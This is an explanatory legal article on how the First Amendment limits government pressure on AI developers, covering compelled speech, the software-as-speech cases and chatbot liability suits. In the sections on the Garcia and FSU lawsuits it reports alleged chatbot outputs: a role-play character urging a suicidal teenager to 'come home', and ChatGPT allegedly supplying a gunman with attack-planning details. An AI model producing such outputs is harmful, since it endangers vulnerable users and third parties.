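# Government Pressure on AI Developers and the First Amendment: Jawboning, Compelled Speech and Alignment Requirements

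## How the First Amendment limits what government can ask of an AI developer

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. American officials have tried to change what AI models say and do by passing laws, sending letters, setting contract terms and publicly attacking companies. The developer, the company that trains a model and decides how it behaves, can sometimes argue that this pressure is unconstitutional. Jawboning is government pressure on a private party to change speech when no law or order requires the change. Compelled speech is speech that government forces a person or company to make, carry or alter. An alignment requirement is a legal duty, backed by a penalty, to make a model behave in a specified way or to follow specified safety practices. Because courts have more than 80 years of modern precedent on speech but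 very little on AI, most of the argument is about which older cases apply.

A state energy official who thinks a popular chatbot's answers about nuclear power are unfairly negative might ask the legislature for a statute requiring every chatbot in the state to describe nuclear power as safe, on pain of a fine. That statute would raise the most straightforward First Amendment question, which is whether the state is dictating what someone says and, if so, whether it has a strong enough reason. A milder disclosure rule would leave the answers alone but require the developer to publish a summary of the writings on energy that it used in training. This is also compelled speech, but it consists of facts about the company's own product, and courts tend to review such requirements less strictly.

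The official could instead offer state contracts only to developers whose models give the preferred answer. A state has a lot of freedom to choose what it buys, so the dispute would be over whether the offer imposes an unconstitutional condition by requiring developers to give up a constitutional right to get a benefit. If the state then punished a developer for refusing and saying why, the developer could bring a retaliation claim.

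The official might also write the developer a letter. Threatening an investigation in that letter can violate the First Amendment even if no law has been passed, because officials may not coerce a private party into suppressing speech for them. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). If the official instead encloses reactor safety data and asks the developer to take another look, that is usually lawful persuasion. In Senate testimony, Volokh (2025), a law professor who helped represent the NRA in that case, warned that coercion and persuasion can be hard to tell apart, since a request from an official may imply a threat.

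### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment applies in each of these scenarios because a government official is behind the change. With few exceptions, the Free Speech Clause limits only the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for legislators, counts federal, state and local laws as government action, along with less formal policies and individual enforcement decisions. A developer is a private party, so it can train its chatbot to praise nuclear power, criticize it or decline to discuss it, and a user who dislikes the result ordinarily has no First Amendment claim against the company.

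A developer that rewrites a model's answer because customers complained has made a business decision, which raises no constitutional issue. If it makes the same edit because an official threatened an investigation, the edit can be the product of a constitutional violation, since the government has used a threat to get a change it could not order. The official can still argue for the change in public, because the First Amendment generally does not limit the government's own speech.

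### Why forcing speech counts like forbidding it

The Supreme Court treats an order to speak much like an order to keep quiet, because both take away the speaker's choice of what to say. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Court held that the state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance, writing that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion (National Constitution Center). In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), New Hampshire had prosecuted a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plates. The Court recognized a "right to refrain from speaking at all" and held that the state could not turn his car into a "mobile billboard" (FindLaw). In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Court ruled 6–3 that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for marriages she did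 not endorse, and that speakers keep their rights when they work for pay or through a company (official summary, Justia).

For a chatbot, there is almost no difference between compelling speech and forbidding it, because a user who asks a question gets one answer. For example, an order to call nuclear power safe is, in practice, also an order to stop calling it dangerous.

Justice Rehnquist's dissent in *Wooley* offers a respectable argument for the other side. He thought the First Amendment applied only if the state made a citizen appear to be "asserting as true" the state's message, and that no one would take a license plate's motto as a statement of the driver's beliefs. A government could make the same argument for requiring a chatbot to display a notice labeled as the state's. The majority rejected this reasoning for license plates, so the label would not be a complete defense. But the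 state would still be in a stronger position than if it required changes to the model's ordinary answers, which users may well attribute to the developer.

A more basic objection is that a chatbot is a product and its output is not speech. *303 Creative* gives developers only limited help against this objection because Colorado had agreed before trial that the designer's websites were expressive. When the state later argued that she was selling an ordinary commercial product, the Court held that concession against it. A state is unlikely to concede that a chatbot's output is expressive. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues on the states' side that any restriction the law allows on a product or service in the physical world is also allowed on its digital counterpart. The free speech group FIRE replies that if AI output has no protection,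 officials can mandate the answers they want instead of pressuring developers for them.

Whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs is an open question. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs are protected speech, but acknowledges that the first court to face the issue said it was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage, and that the case then settled.

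A state probably cannot avoid First Amendment limits by relabeling speech as something else. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado defended the ban as a regulation of treatment, but Kaley Chiles, the counselor who sued, only talked with her clients. The Court held that calling her speech a "treatment" did not turn it into conduct, and that the law as applied to her discriminated by viewpoint because it allowed counselors to support a gender transition but not to discourage one. The same reasoning would apply to a state that relabeled its nuclear-power rule a product safety standard. But Chiles is a person whose speech was plainly her own, and the ruling does not settle whose speech a model's output is, if it is anyone's.

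### Three levels of review

Once a court decides that a rule regulates protected speech, it examines whether the government's reasons justify the rule. It applies a stricter test to some kinds of rules than to others.

| Level of review | What usually triggers it | What government must show | How laws fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A content-based law, one that applies to speech because of its subject or message; this includes most orders to say something specific | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | They rarely survive |
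| Intermediate scrutiny | A content-neutral law, a rule on conduct that is partly expressive, or a restriction on commercial speech (the *Central Hudson* test) | A substantial interest, without burdening much more speech than needed | They can survive, but the hurdle is real |
| *Zauderer* review | A required commercial disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information | A reasonable connection to a government interest such as preventing deception, and no undue burden | Most survive, once a court agrees that this test applies |

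The nuclear-power statute would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail. It favors one opinion, which courts call viewpoint discrimination and sometimes strike down without applying the test. The state also has an obvious less restrictive alternative, which is to run its own advertising campaign. The same official would have a better case for a rule barring chatbots from coaching children in self-harm. That rule is also content-based, but the Court has accepted the well-being of minors as a compelling interest, as it has national security. The dispute would be over whether the rule restricted more speech than necessary.

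A rule with a good purpose can still fail for lack of evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that government must point to an actual problem, and that for preventive restrictions it must show both that the problem is serious and that the measure will materially help to solve it. This matters for alignment requirements because many of them aim at harms that have not happened yet. A legislature that relies on test results from current models is in a stronger position than one that relies on forecasts.

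Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, which regulate speech without regard to its message. A law that ended every child's chatbot session after two hours, whatever the topic, would probably qualify. Courts also apply this test to restrictions on commercial speech. That category centers on speech that proposes a transaction, so it includes a developer's advertisement for its chatbot. The chatbot's statements about reactors fit it much less well.

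*Zauderer* review takes its name from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, and courts disagree about when it applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, trace much of the uncertainty to a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to notices at crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, still upheld a required notice about cell phone radiation under *Zauderer*. Later rulings struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation. A minority of judges would confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct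 misleading commercial speech.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about the product and to avoid asking for judgments on contested issues. By this standard, the energy official could probably make a developer list its main data sources, but making it explain how its model is biased against nuclear power would be much riskier.

The form of the lawsuit also matters. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks a court to strike down a law in all or most of its applications. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff asks only for protection in its own situation, as Chiles did. The Supreme Court disfavors facial challenges because they often rest on guesses about how officials will enforce a law and can block it before anyone has tried to apply it constitutionally. This is a serious obstacle to facial challenges against AI statutes, because one definition of "AI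 system" may cover a chatbot, an image generator and an agent that moves money between accounts. A rule against moving money without the owner's permission regulates conduct, regardless of how it affects a chatbot's essays. If a facial challenge fails, another developer may still win a suit over its own model, but that win may leave the statute in force for everyone else.

### Speech outside the protection

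Some speech gets little or no protection, and here government has much more room. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024), a short guide to these categories, lists the following:

- Incitement, which is speech directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. General advocacy of violence does not qualify.
- True threats, in which a speaker seriously expresses an intent to commit unlawful violence against particular people and at least recklessly disregards how they will take it.
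- Speech integral to criminal conduct, such as soliciting a crime or conspiring to commit one.
- Fraud and defamation. False statements as such are not a category.
- Obscenity and child sexual abuse material. If an image depicts no actual child, it may count as protected speech unless it is legally obscene, a gap that matters for image generators.
- Fighting words, a category under which the Court has upheld nothing since 1942.

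The Court has been unwilling to add to the list of unprotected categories of speech. It refused to add violent entertainment and depictions of animal cruelty, and in *Chiles* it refused to add speech that a state considers substandard care. "Misinformation" and "dangerous AI output" are not on the list either. A state that wanted to bar a model from explaining how to build a weapon would probably have to show that the explanation falls within an existing category, such as speech integral to a crime, or satisfy strict scrutiny. Even within a category, the government must be evenhanded. A law against defamation, for example, can't cover only defamation of the nuclear industry.

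These exceptions also apply to chatbots, but applying them can be difficult. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, points out that the First Amendment does not bar a defamation claim over a chatbot's harmful falsehood about a real person, but that a court may still have to decide who the speaker is. The exceptions for incitement and threats seem even harder to apply, because their definitions depend on what a speaker meant or knew.

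### Where a developer shapes a model

The developer first collects an enormous body of training data, made up of text and often images, and discards some of it. It then runs a training process that sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Training data with a great deal about Chernobyl and little about ordinary reactors may well affect the model's answers. Next, the developer trains the model for behavior. People or other models rate sample answers, sometimes against a training constitution, a written set of principles that the developer trains the model to follow. Further training shifts the weights toward answers that rate well. Redoing any of this can be slow and expensive.

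System instructions are much quicker to change. They are plain-language directions that the developer places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Filters are separate programs that check a question or a draft answer and can block it. Usage restrictions are contract terms that forbid customers from using the model for certain purposes, such as running a reactor's controls.

Government demands can apply to each of these points. A statute that regulates a model's answers lets the developer decide where to make the change, and a developer in a hurry will probably edit the system instructions or add a filter. A disclosure rule can require a developer to release information about its training data without changing the data. A government customer has the most direct influence over usage restrictions, because it is a party to the contract that contains them.

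In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, an advocacy paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Bartholdi (2026) argues that selecting training data, setting alignment objectives and shaping guardrails are all protected editorial choices. The claim seems strongest for system instructions. A developer writes them in sentences, and an order to insert "describe nuclear power as safe" comes close to an order to recite a pledge. An order to remove a filter would force the developer to let through material it had decided to withhold. Massachusetts similarly tried to make the organizers of a Boston parade include a group they wanted to leave out, and the Supreme Court ruled for the organizers in *Hurley* (1995). The claim is harder to make for training data, which is closer to what an author reads than to what the author says, and harder still for usage restrictions, which mostly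 govern what a customer does.

Government could also regulate the finished weights, for example by requiring a license before release. Such a rule may be a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025), who consider release licensing sound policy, think in *Governing AI R&D* that it would likely survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights. This view is hard to reconcile with Bartholdi's position. The weights result from a developer's choices about data and behavior, so a court that protected those choices would need a reason not to protect the weights.

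## The encryption code cases: when software counts as speech

The closest precedents on whether a model's weights are speech concern ordinary computer code. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software on national security grounds, and eventually treated posting a program online as an export. Daniel Bernstein had developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, two short computer programs and a set of English instructions, and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them. Officials told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed a license for all three. They dropped the demand for the paper only after he sued.

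### Code that programmers read

Bernstein won 2–1 in the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The court began by distinguishing source code from object code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which other programmers can read. A computer can't run it until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the 1s and 0s that control the machine. Cryptographers told the court that they use source code to explain methods to each other because it is very precise and colleagues can compile and test it. The court compared this to mathematicians' use of equations. Snuffle was a good example of code used to explain a method, since Bernstein had left out a component it needed to encrypt anything.

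After accepting that source code was expression, the court held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the applicant could not challenge the refusal in court. Officials had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. The judges kept their holding narrow, writing that much software is surely not expressive and leaving open how they would treat a restriction that did not depend on an official's unlimited discretion.

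The government argued that it was regulating only what encryption code does, not the ideas in it. The court replied that on this theory even "one drop of 'direct functionality'" would override a speaker's rights. It noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not let officials license speech in order to control its effects. Developers now direct models with system instructions in plain English, so a rule that anything a machine can follow is not speech would deny protection to ordinary prose.

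Judge Nelson, dissenting, agreed that Bernstein was using code to express ideas, but thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt their messages, not read the code. He therefore considered exporting it more like supplying a tool than like speaking. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own academic work, without blocking them for everyone else.

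On September 30, 1999, in an order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor. Lawyers still cite the opinion's reasoning, but it binds no court. The loss of this precedent matters for AI because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where several of the leading developers have their headquarters.

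The first of these rulings that still stands is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing, told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the restricted code. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that the code's function overshadowed anything it expressed.

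The Sixth Circuit reversed. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that a court should consider the code's function later, when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating. The court did not decide whether the export rules Junger challenged were constitutional. The government had since amended them, so the court sent the case back for the trial judge to review the new version.

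### What code does when it runs

*Junger* left open how much a program's function should reduce its First Amendment protection. The Second Circuit's answer in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was much better for the government. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted an article along with DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from a DVD so that a user can copy the movie. Eight film studios sued him under a federal law against trafficking in tools that defeat copy protection. The court agreed with Corley that code can be speech, but it upheld an order forbidding him to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it.

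Its reasoning went as follows:

- Instructions are speech if they convey information to a person. A recipe doesn't lose protection because it requires an oven, and a program doesn't lose it because it requires a computer.
- But a recipe has no effect until a cook reads it and decides to act. Code can do its work after a single click by someone who understands none of it, so it has a nonspeech part as well as a speech part.
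- The law restricted DeCSS because it unlocks DVDs, regardless of what it might teach a reader. The court therefore treated the restriction as content-neutral. It compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys, some of which happen to have a slogan on them.
- A content-neutral rule gets intermediate scrutiny. Preventing piracy was a substantial interest, and Corley had not suggested a milder restriction that would work for a program that anyone could spread around the world instantly.

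The most debatable step is the claim that the law applied regardless of what the code expressed. The government can describe almost any restriction on code as a restriction on its function, and if courts always accept that description, they will rarely apply strict scrutiny. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs evidence of a real harm, as the Sixth Circuit stressed in *Junger*. Such evidence was easy to find in *Corley* because DeCSS was already on hundreds of websites.

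### Software that tells people what to do

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a year before *Corley*, the Second Circuit decided that some software output is not speech. The defendants sold Recurrence, a program that used live currency prices to generate signals to buy or sell futures contracts. They advertised spectacular profits based on simulated trades without disclosing that the trades were simulated, and customers who followed the signals lost money. The Commission charged the defendants with fraud and with failing to register as trading advisors. They argued that Recurrence was speech, so requiring them to register before selling it was a prior restraint.

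The court rejected this defense because of how the defendants had sold the product. They told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing", and customers were supposed to act on them without making any decision. The signals were in words, but the court thought they served the same purpose as a switch that starts or stops a machine. It saw no constitutional difference between Recurrence and a system that sent its trades to the market electronically.

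The court limited this holding. It acknowledged that some buyers doubtless used Recurrence as a source of advice, and that its signals may well have been protected speech for them. It told the trial judge to narrow an injunction that would have required registration even if the defendants published the program as a commentary on the markets. It also warned against reading the decision to cover orders and instructions in general, since doctors and religious leaders routinely give them.

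In *Corley*, the Second Circuit reconciled the two cases by distinguishing the audiences a programmer can address through code. Commands to a computer are never protected. Messages to the program's user may be protected, but those from the product in *Vartuli* were not. Bernstein, Junger and Corley based their claims on what code communicates to other programmers, which the *Vartuli* court had not considered.

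### The gun files and the 2026 test

The latest appellate ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a letter threatening to sue unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents, and the company took them off its website. That November the legislature made it a crime to provide anyone in the state except a licensed manufacturer with digital instructions that may be used to print a gun. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the letter and the law restricted speech.

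The Third Circuit ruled against them on February 12. Under its two-stage test, a court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the code. It does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". If the code is covered, the court then asks how much protection it gets and whether the government's reasons are good enough. The challenger must allege facts that let a court answer the first question.

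Defense Distributed's complaint grouped together files ready to print, design files, and plain text about assembly methods and federal gun laws, and the plaintiffs did not specify which technical files were which. The trial judge had explained what information was missing and offered them a chance to add it, but they appealed instead.

Both sides have somewhat overstated the result. Everytown Law, which supports gun regulation, says the ruling confirms that the Constitution lets states restrict these files. But the court never weighed New Jersey's reasons, so another publisher with a better complaint could still win. The Second Amendment Foundation complains in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. But the substance of the test is what a file is for and who reads it, which the plaintiffs were in the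 best position to explain.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. In an August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only with further signs of expressiveness, and argued that the appeals courts are now split. *Junger* protected source code as a type of writing, and *Corley* protected instructions that a person can understand. Unlike those decisions, the newer test also requires a challenger to describe how people use the particular code or what its author meant it to do. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists a September 11 deadline for New Jersey's response.

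### Papers, training code, weights and agents

A research paper on a training method is the easiest case. It has no function until someone reads it, so it passes the Third Circuit's first stage. Even the State Department eventually conceded that Bernstein could publish his paper without a license. To keep a dangerous method secret, a government would need a prior restraint on scientific writing, which usually requires proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher, who favor classifying some AI research, accept that their proposal would probably have to meet this standard. They also think courts may give corporate research less protection than university research.

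Training code, the program that sets a model's weights, resembles the code in *Junger*. Engineers write it in ordinary programming languages, discuss it and learn from each other's versions. A developer that publishes it for other engineers to study can easily allege an expressive use. But a law that limited the size of training runs would regulate running the code in a data center, and the developer would still be free to show the code to anyone. Under *Corley*, the commands that the code gives to the computers there are not protected.

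Model weights are the hard case because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and no one reads through. The argument for protecting them starts from *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit wrote that a novel spelled out in 1s and 0s would have the same protection as one in English, that experienced programmers often read even object code, and that the ease of understanding a work is irrelevant. The court also cited economists who publish their models' code so that others can judge the models. Researchers who release weights similarly let others check the developer's claims and examine the numbers for clues about how the model works, which would be difficult from a written description alone.

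Mark and Scher reply that nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter, and that weights are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. This misreads the opinion, in which the court expressed no view on object code because Snuffle did not include any and nobody had submitted evidence about how cryptographers use it.

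A better version of their reply comes from the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, which the Second Circuit discussed in a footnote. Handing someone a padlock is a good way to show how it works, but a padlock is not speech. The court answered that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation that people can understand. It's unclear whether that answer works for weights. Object code is at least a translation of something a programmer wrote, and each instruction has a defined meaning. A single weight has no such meaning, and what researchers learn from studying weights may be more like what an engineer learns from taking apart a lock.

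Under the Third Circuit's test, the outcome may depend on the circumstances of the release. A university group that publishes model weights with a paper so that others can repeat its experiments has a decent argument that it intends an expressive use, but the argument is much weaker for a company that ships weights inside a product.

Even if weights are speech, a court that followed *Corley* could uphold limits on publishing them. If a state restricted the release of models that can break into computer networks on their own, the rule would, like the ban on DeCSS, target what the software does when someone runs it. The state could also point out that a developer can't recall weights once other people have copied them, a concern similar to the one about instant distribution that persuaded the court in *Corley*. The state would still have to show that the danger was real, and a licensing system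 would face the objections to unlimited official discretion that Bernstein raised.

The analogy to DeCSS fails when the model's function is to write. A state might restrict a model's weights because officials dislike its answers about elections. The state could argue that it is regulating only the weights' function, but that function is to produce text, and the state objects to the text's content. Courts should probably not treat such a rule as content-neutral, though *Corley* gives no direct guidance.

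*Vartuli* is the closest precedent for an agent that makes purchases. When the agent sends an order to a shop's website, no one reads the message and decides whether to agree with it. The Second Circuit compared Recurrence to a similar system, software that triggers trades electronically. A law requiring the agent to get its owner's approval before spending more than $100 would therefore regulate conduct. A law about what the agent may say when it writes its owner a comparison of washing machines would raise a much more serious First Amendment question. Marketing could also matter, because a developer that tells customers to let the agent shop without checking its choices makes its product look more like Recurrence.

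### Whose speech a program's words are

Bernstein, Junger and Corley wanted to publish code, and the courts asked what the code communicated to a reader. Those rulings protect an author of code, but they do not decide whose speech a program's output is, if anyone's. No one thinks a letter typed in a word processor is the programmer's speech, even if the word processor's source code is.

*Vartuli* came closest to this question, since Recurrence's signals were a program's output. The Second Circuit wrote that the signals might be speech when customers treated them as advice, but it did not say whose speech they would be. It didn't need to, because people had designed the program and were selling its signals as their own system. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know what the model will say in a given conversation, so whether chatbot output is protected had to be litigated separately.

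All of these cases were about limits on distributing software or about registering to sell it. None involved an order to change how a program behaves, as an alignment requirement might. A developer that objects to such an order can cite *Junger* to show that code may be speech. But to argue that the government can't make it write different code, it has to rely on compelled speech cases such as *Wooley* and *303 Creative*, which did not concern what software does when it runs.

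## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot's words are protected

The first American court to consider whether a chatbot's words are protected speech was hearing a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app, made by Character Technologies, lets users chat with AI characters that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family, quit his basketball team and began seeing a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the character he had written about urged him to come home to her.

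His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the technology. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the platform had no way to notify an adult when her son confided suicidal thoughts. No jury weighed her allegations, and the judge who ruled on the First Amendment had to assume they were true.

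### The company's defense

Garcia is a private citizen, but the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a court's order to pay damages counts as government action. A defendant can therefore raise the First Amendment as a defense in a private suit over speech.

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Courthouse News, it cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and its lawyer argued that "the medium makes no difference". *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, agrees that courts have consistently thrown out such claims before any evidence comes in.

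The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive the characters' words, and much less on any right of its own to publish them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critique of the ruling, law professor Goldman (2025) suggests that the company avoided claiming to be the publisher of its chatbot's words so that it could still deny having published them if someone sued it for defamation. Goldman thinks this choice deprived the company of some of its strongest arguments.

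### What the judge decided and what she left open

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward, but she agreed with the company that it could assert its users' rights. People can normally assert only their own rights in court, but a seller can assert its customers' rights when they would lose access to something. Conway compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

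The company still had to show that its users had a speech right at stake. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, a medium the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway replied that the answer depends on how the two are alike. Games communicate ideas through dialogue and plot, and in her view the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together also communicate ideas.

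Her doubts came from Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular opinion carries out a person's decision to exclude that opinion. But if a platform tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines which ones qualify, a person may not have made the choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output seemed closer to the second case.

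She also let the product liability claims proceed, as long as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions within it.

Conway left open whether language models are speech, as the legal news service MLex noted. Courthouse News incorrectly reported that she had said they are not. She also did not choose a level of scrutiny or consider whether Character Technologies had speech rights of its own.

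Postponing the question still hurt the company. A First Amendment defense is most valuable at the start of a case, because a defendant that wins then avoids the cost of gathering evidence and going to trial. The free speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had presumed the output was not expressive and had ignored some of the people whose rights were at stake. A University of Colorado law clinic, TLPC (2025), had urged her to wait because the First Amendment issues depended on facts not yet established. The clinic is right that some facts still had to be established, such as how closely the company controlled its characters. But the transcripts in Garcia's complaint already show that the replies conveyed ideas and feelings to Sewell, and it isn't clear what further evidence would add on that point.

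### After the order

Character Technologies sought permission to appeal immediately, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties had settled by March 2026, before any appeals court ruled on whether the chatbot's output was speech. The order therefore binds no other judge, and the company never had the chance to make a better argument on a full record.

Barthold, the TechFreedom lawyer who defends developers' training choices as editorial, complains that in 2025 the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina trial court also relied on Barrett's concurrence. Her distinction is therefore gaining acceptance, but those cases were about social media and don't settle anything about chatbots.

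The next test may come from lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Authorities said ChatGPT had given the gunman information about timing, location and weapons (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court. According to News From The States, her complaint alleges that any thinking human would have realized from the conversations that the gunman was planning an attack, and that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to. A survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

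In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October the widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If OpenAI had no duty to warn under ordinary Florida law, much of the case could end without a ruling on the First Amendment.

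### The developer as speaker

A developer that claims its chatbot's words as its own speech can point to its choices about training data, behavior and system instructions. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, was an early argument that a company's speech rights can extend to what its model produces. Barthold adds evidence from public reaction. In early 2024, Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google quickly changed the product. Barthold argues that people would have had no reason to care if they hadn't thought of the output as Google's expression.

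The main opposing paper, *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025), argues that developers do not know what a model will output in a given conversation and usually don't want it to convey any particular message. It adds that developers disown the output. For example, Google tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views. Peter Salib, a law professor, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose model can output almost anything, so a company does not communicate any of those possible outputs by building one.

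These objections are convincing for a role-play character that improvises a romance with a teenager, but less so when an answer follows directly from a developer's instruction. If a developer tells its model never to endorse a candidate, the model's refusal to do so is the developer's decision, much as a newspaper's policy against endorsements is the newspaper's. Whether the First Amendment protects that decision as editorial discretion depends on how courts read *Moody*.

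A developer's disclaimer is a weak objection to protecting a chatbot's words, because a newspaper can print a notice that its columnists' opinions are their own and still have the right to publish them. But the disclaimer does make it harder for the developer to argue that a required answer would be taken as the company's own speech, since users have already been told otherwise.

### The user as speaker

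A tenant might ask a chatbot to draft a complaint about the housing authority, then edit the draft and post it online. The post is the tenant's speech, which hardly anyone disputes. FIRE compares AI to other tools people use to express themselves, and Atkinson and colleagues accept that what a user does with a chatbot's output is protected.

They argue that the user's free speech right does not cover generating the output, because the user cannot predict the words and has no constitutional right to the best available writing tool. They compare this to a sculptor who could make something more impressive by firing a machine gun at a block of marble but has no free speech right to the gun.

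This works for machine guns because governments restrict them for reasons unrelated to sculpture. But a law that stopped chatbots from drafting complaints about public agencies would target the complaints. The Supreme Court has been suspicious of laws that single out the tools of expression. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use, although neither is speech.

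Salib thinks a model's output is no one's speech, but that a rule about output can still burden people who use the model as a tool for speaking or who want to read what it produces. The First Amendment would then apply to the rule, though often less strictly than to a ban on someone's own words. Atkinson and colleagues take a fairly similar position, and would apply a weak form of intermediate scrutiny when a rule on output is likely to affect what people go on to say.

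None of this would have helped Character Technologies much. Sewell's messages were his own speech, but he was not using the chatbot's replies to communicate with anyone else.

### The user as listener

A long line of precedents supports the company's argument that users have a right to receive output. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American who wanted to read a Chinese magazine, and did not need to decide whether its publisher had any. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that readers of AI output have a similar interest, whether or not the program has rights, and Barthold makes this his lead argument.

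He also relies on *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book under an ordinance that did not require him to know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing this risk would stock only books he had inspected, so the public would have less to read. A developer that had to pay whenever its model said something harmful would probably also make the model more cautious with everyone.

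But people wrote the magazine and the books. Atkinson and colleagues argue that a listener's right depends on there being speech to hear. They say no one has a right to listen to a parrot, and someone who finds a profound message in the shape of a rock cannot stop the city from removing it. Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing a speaker's right to speak. He also treats *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) as a draw, since the Court accepted that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist but let the government keep him out of the country.

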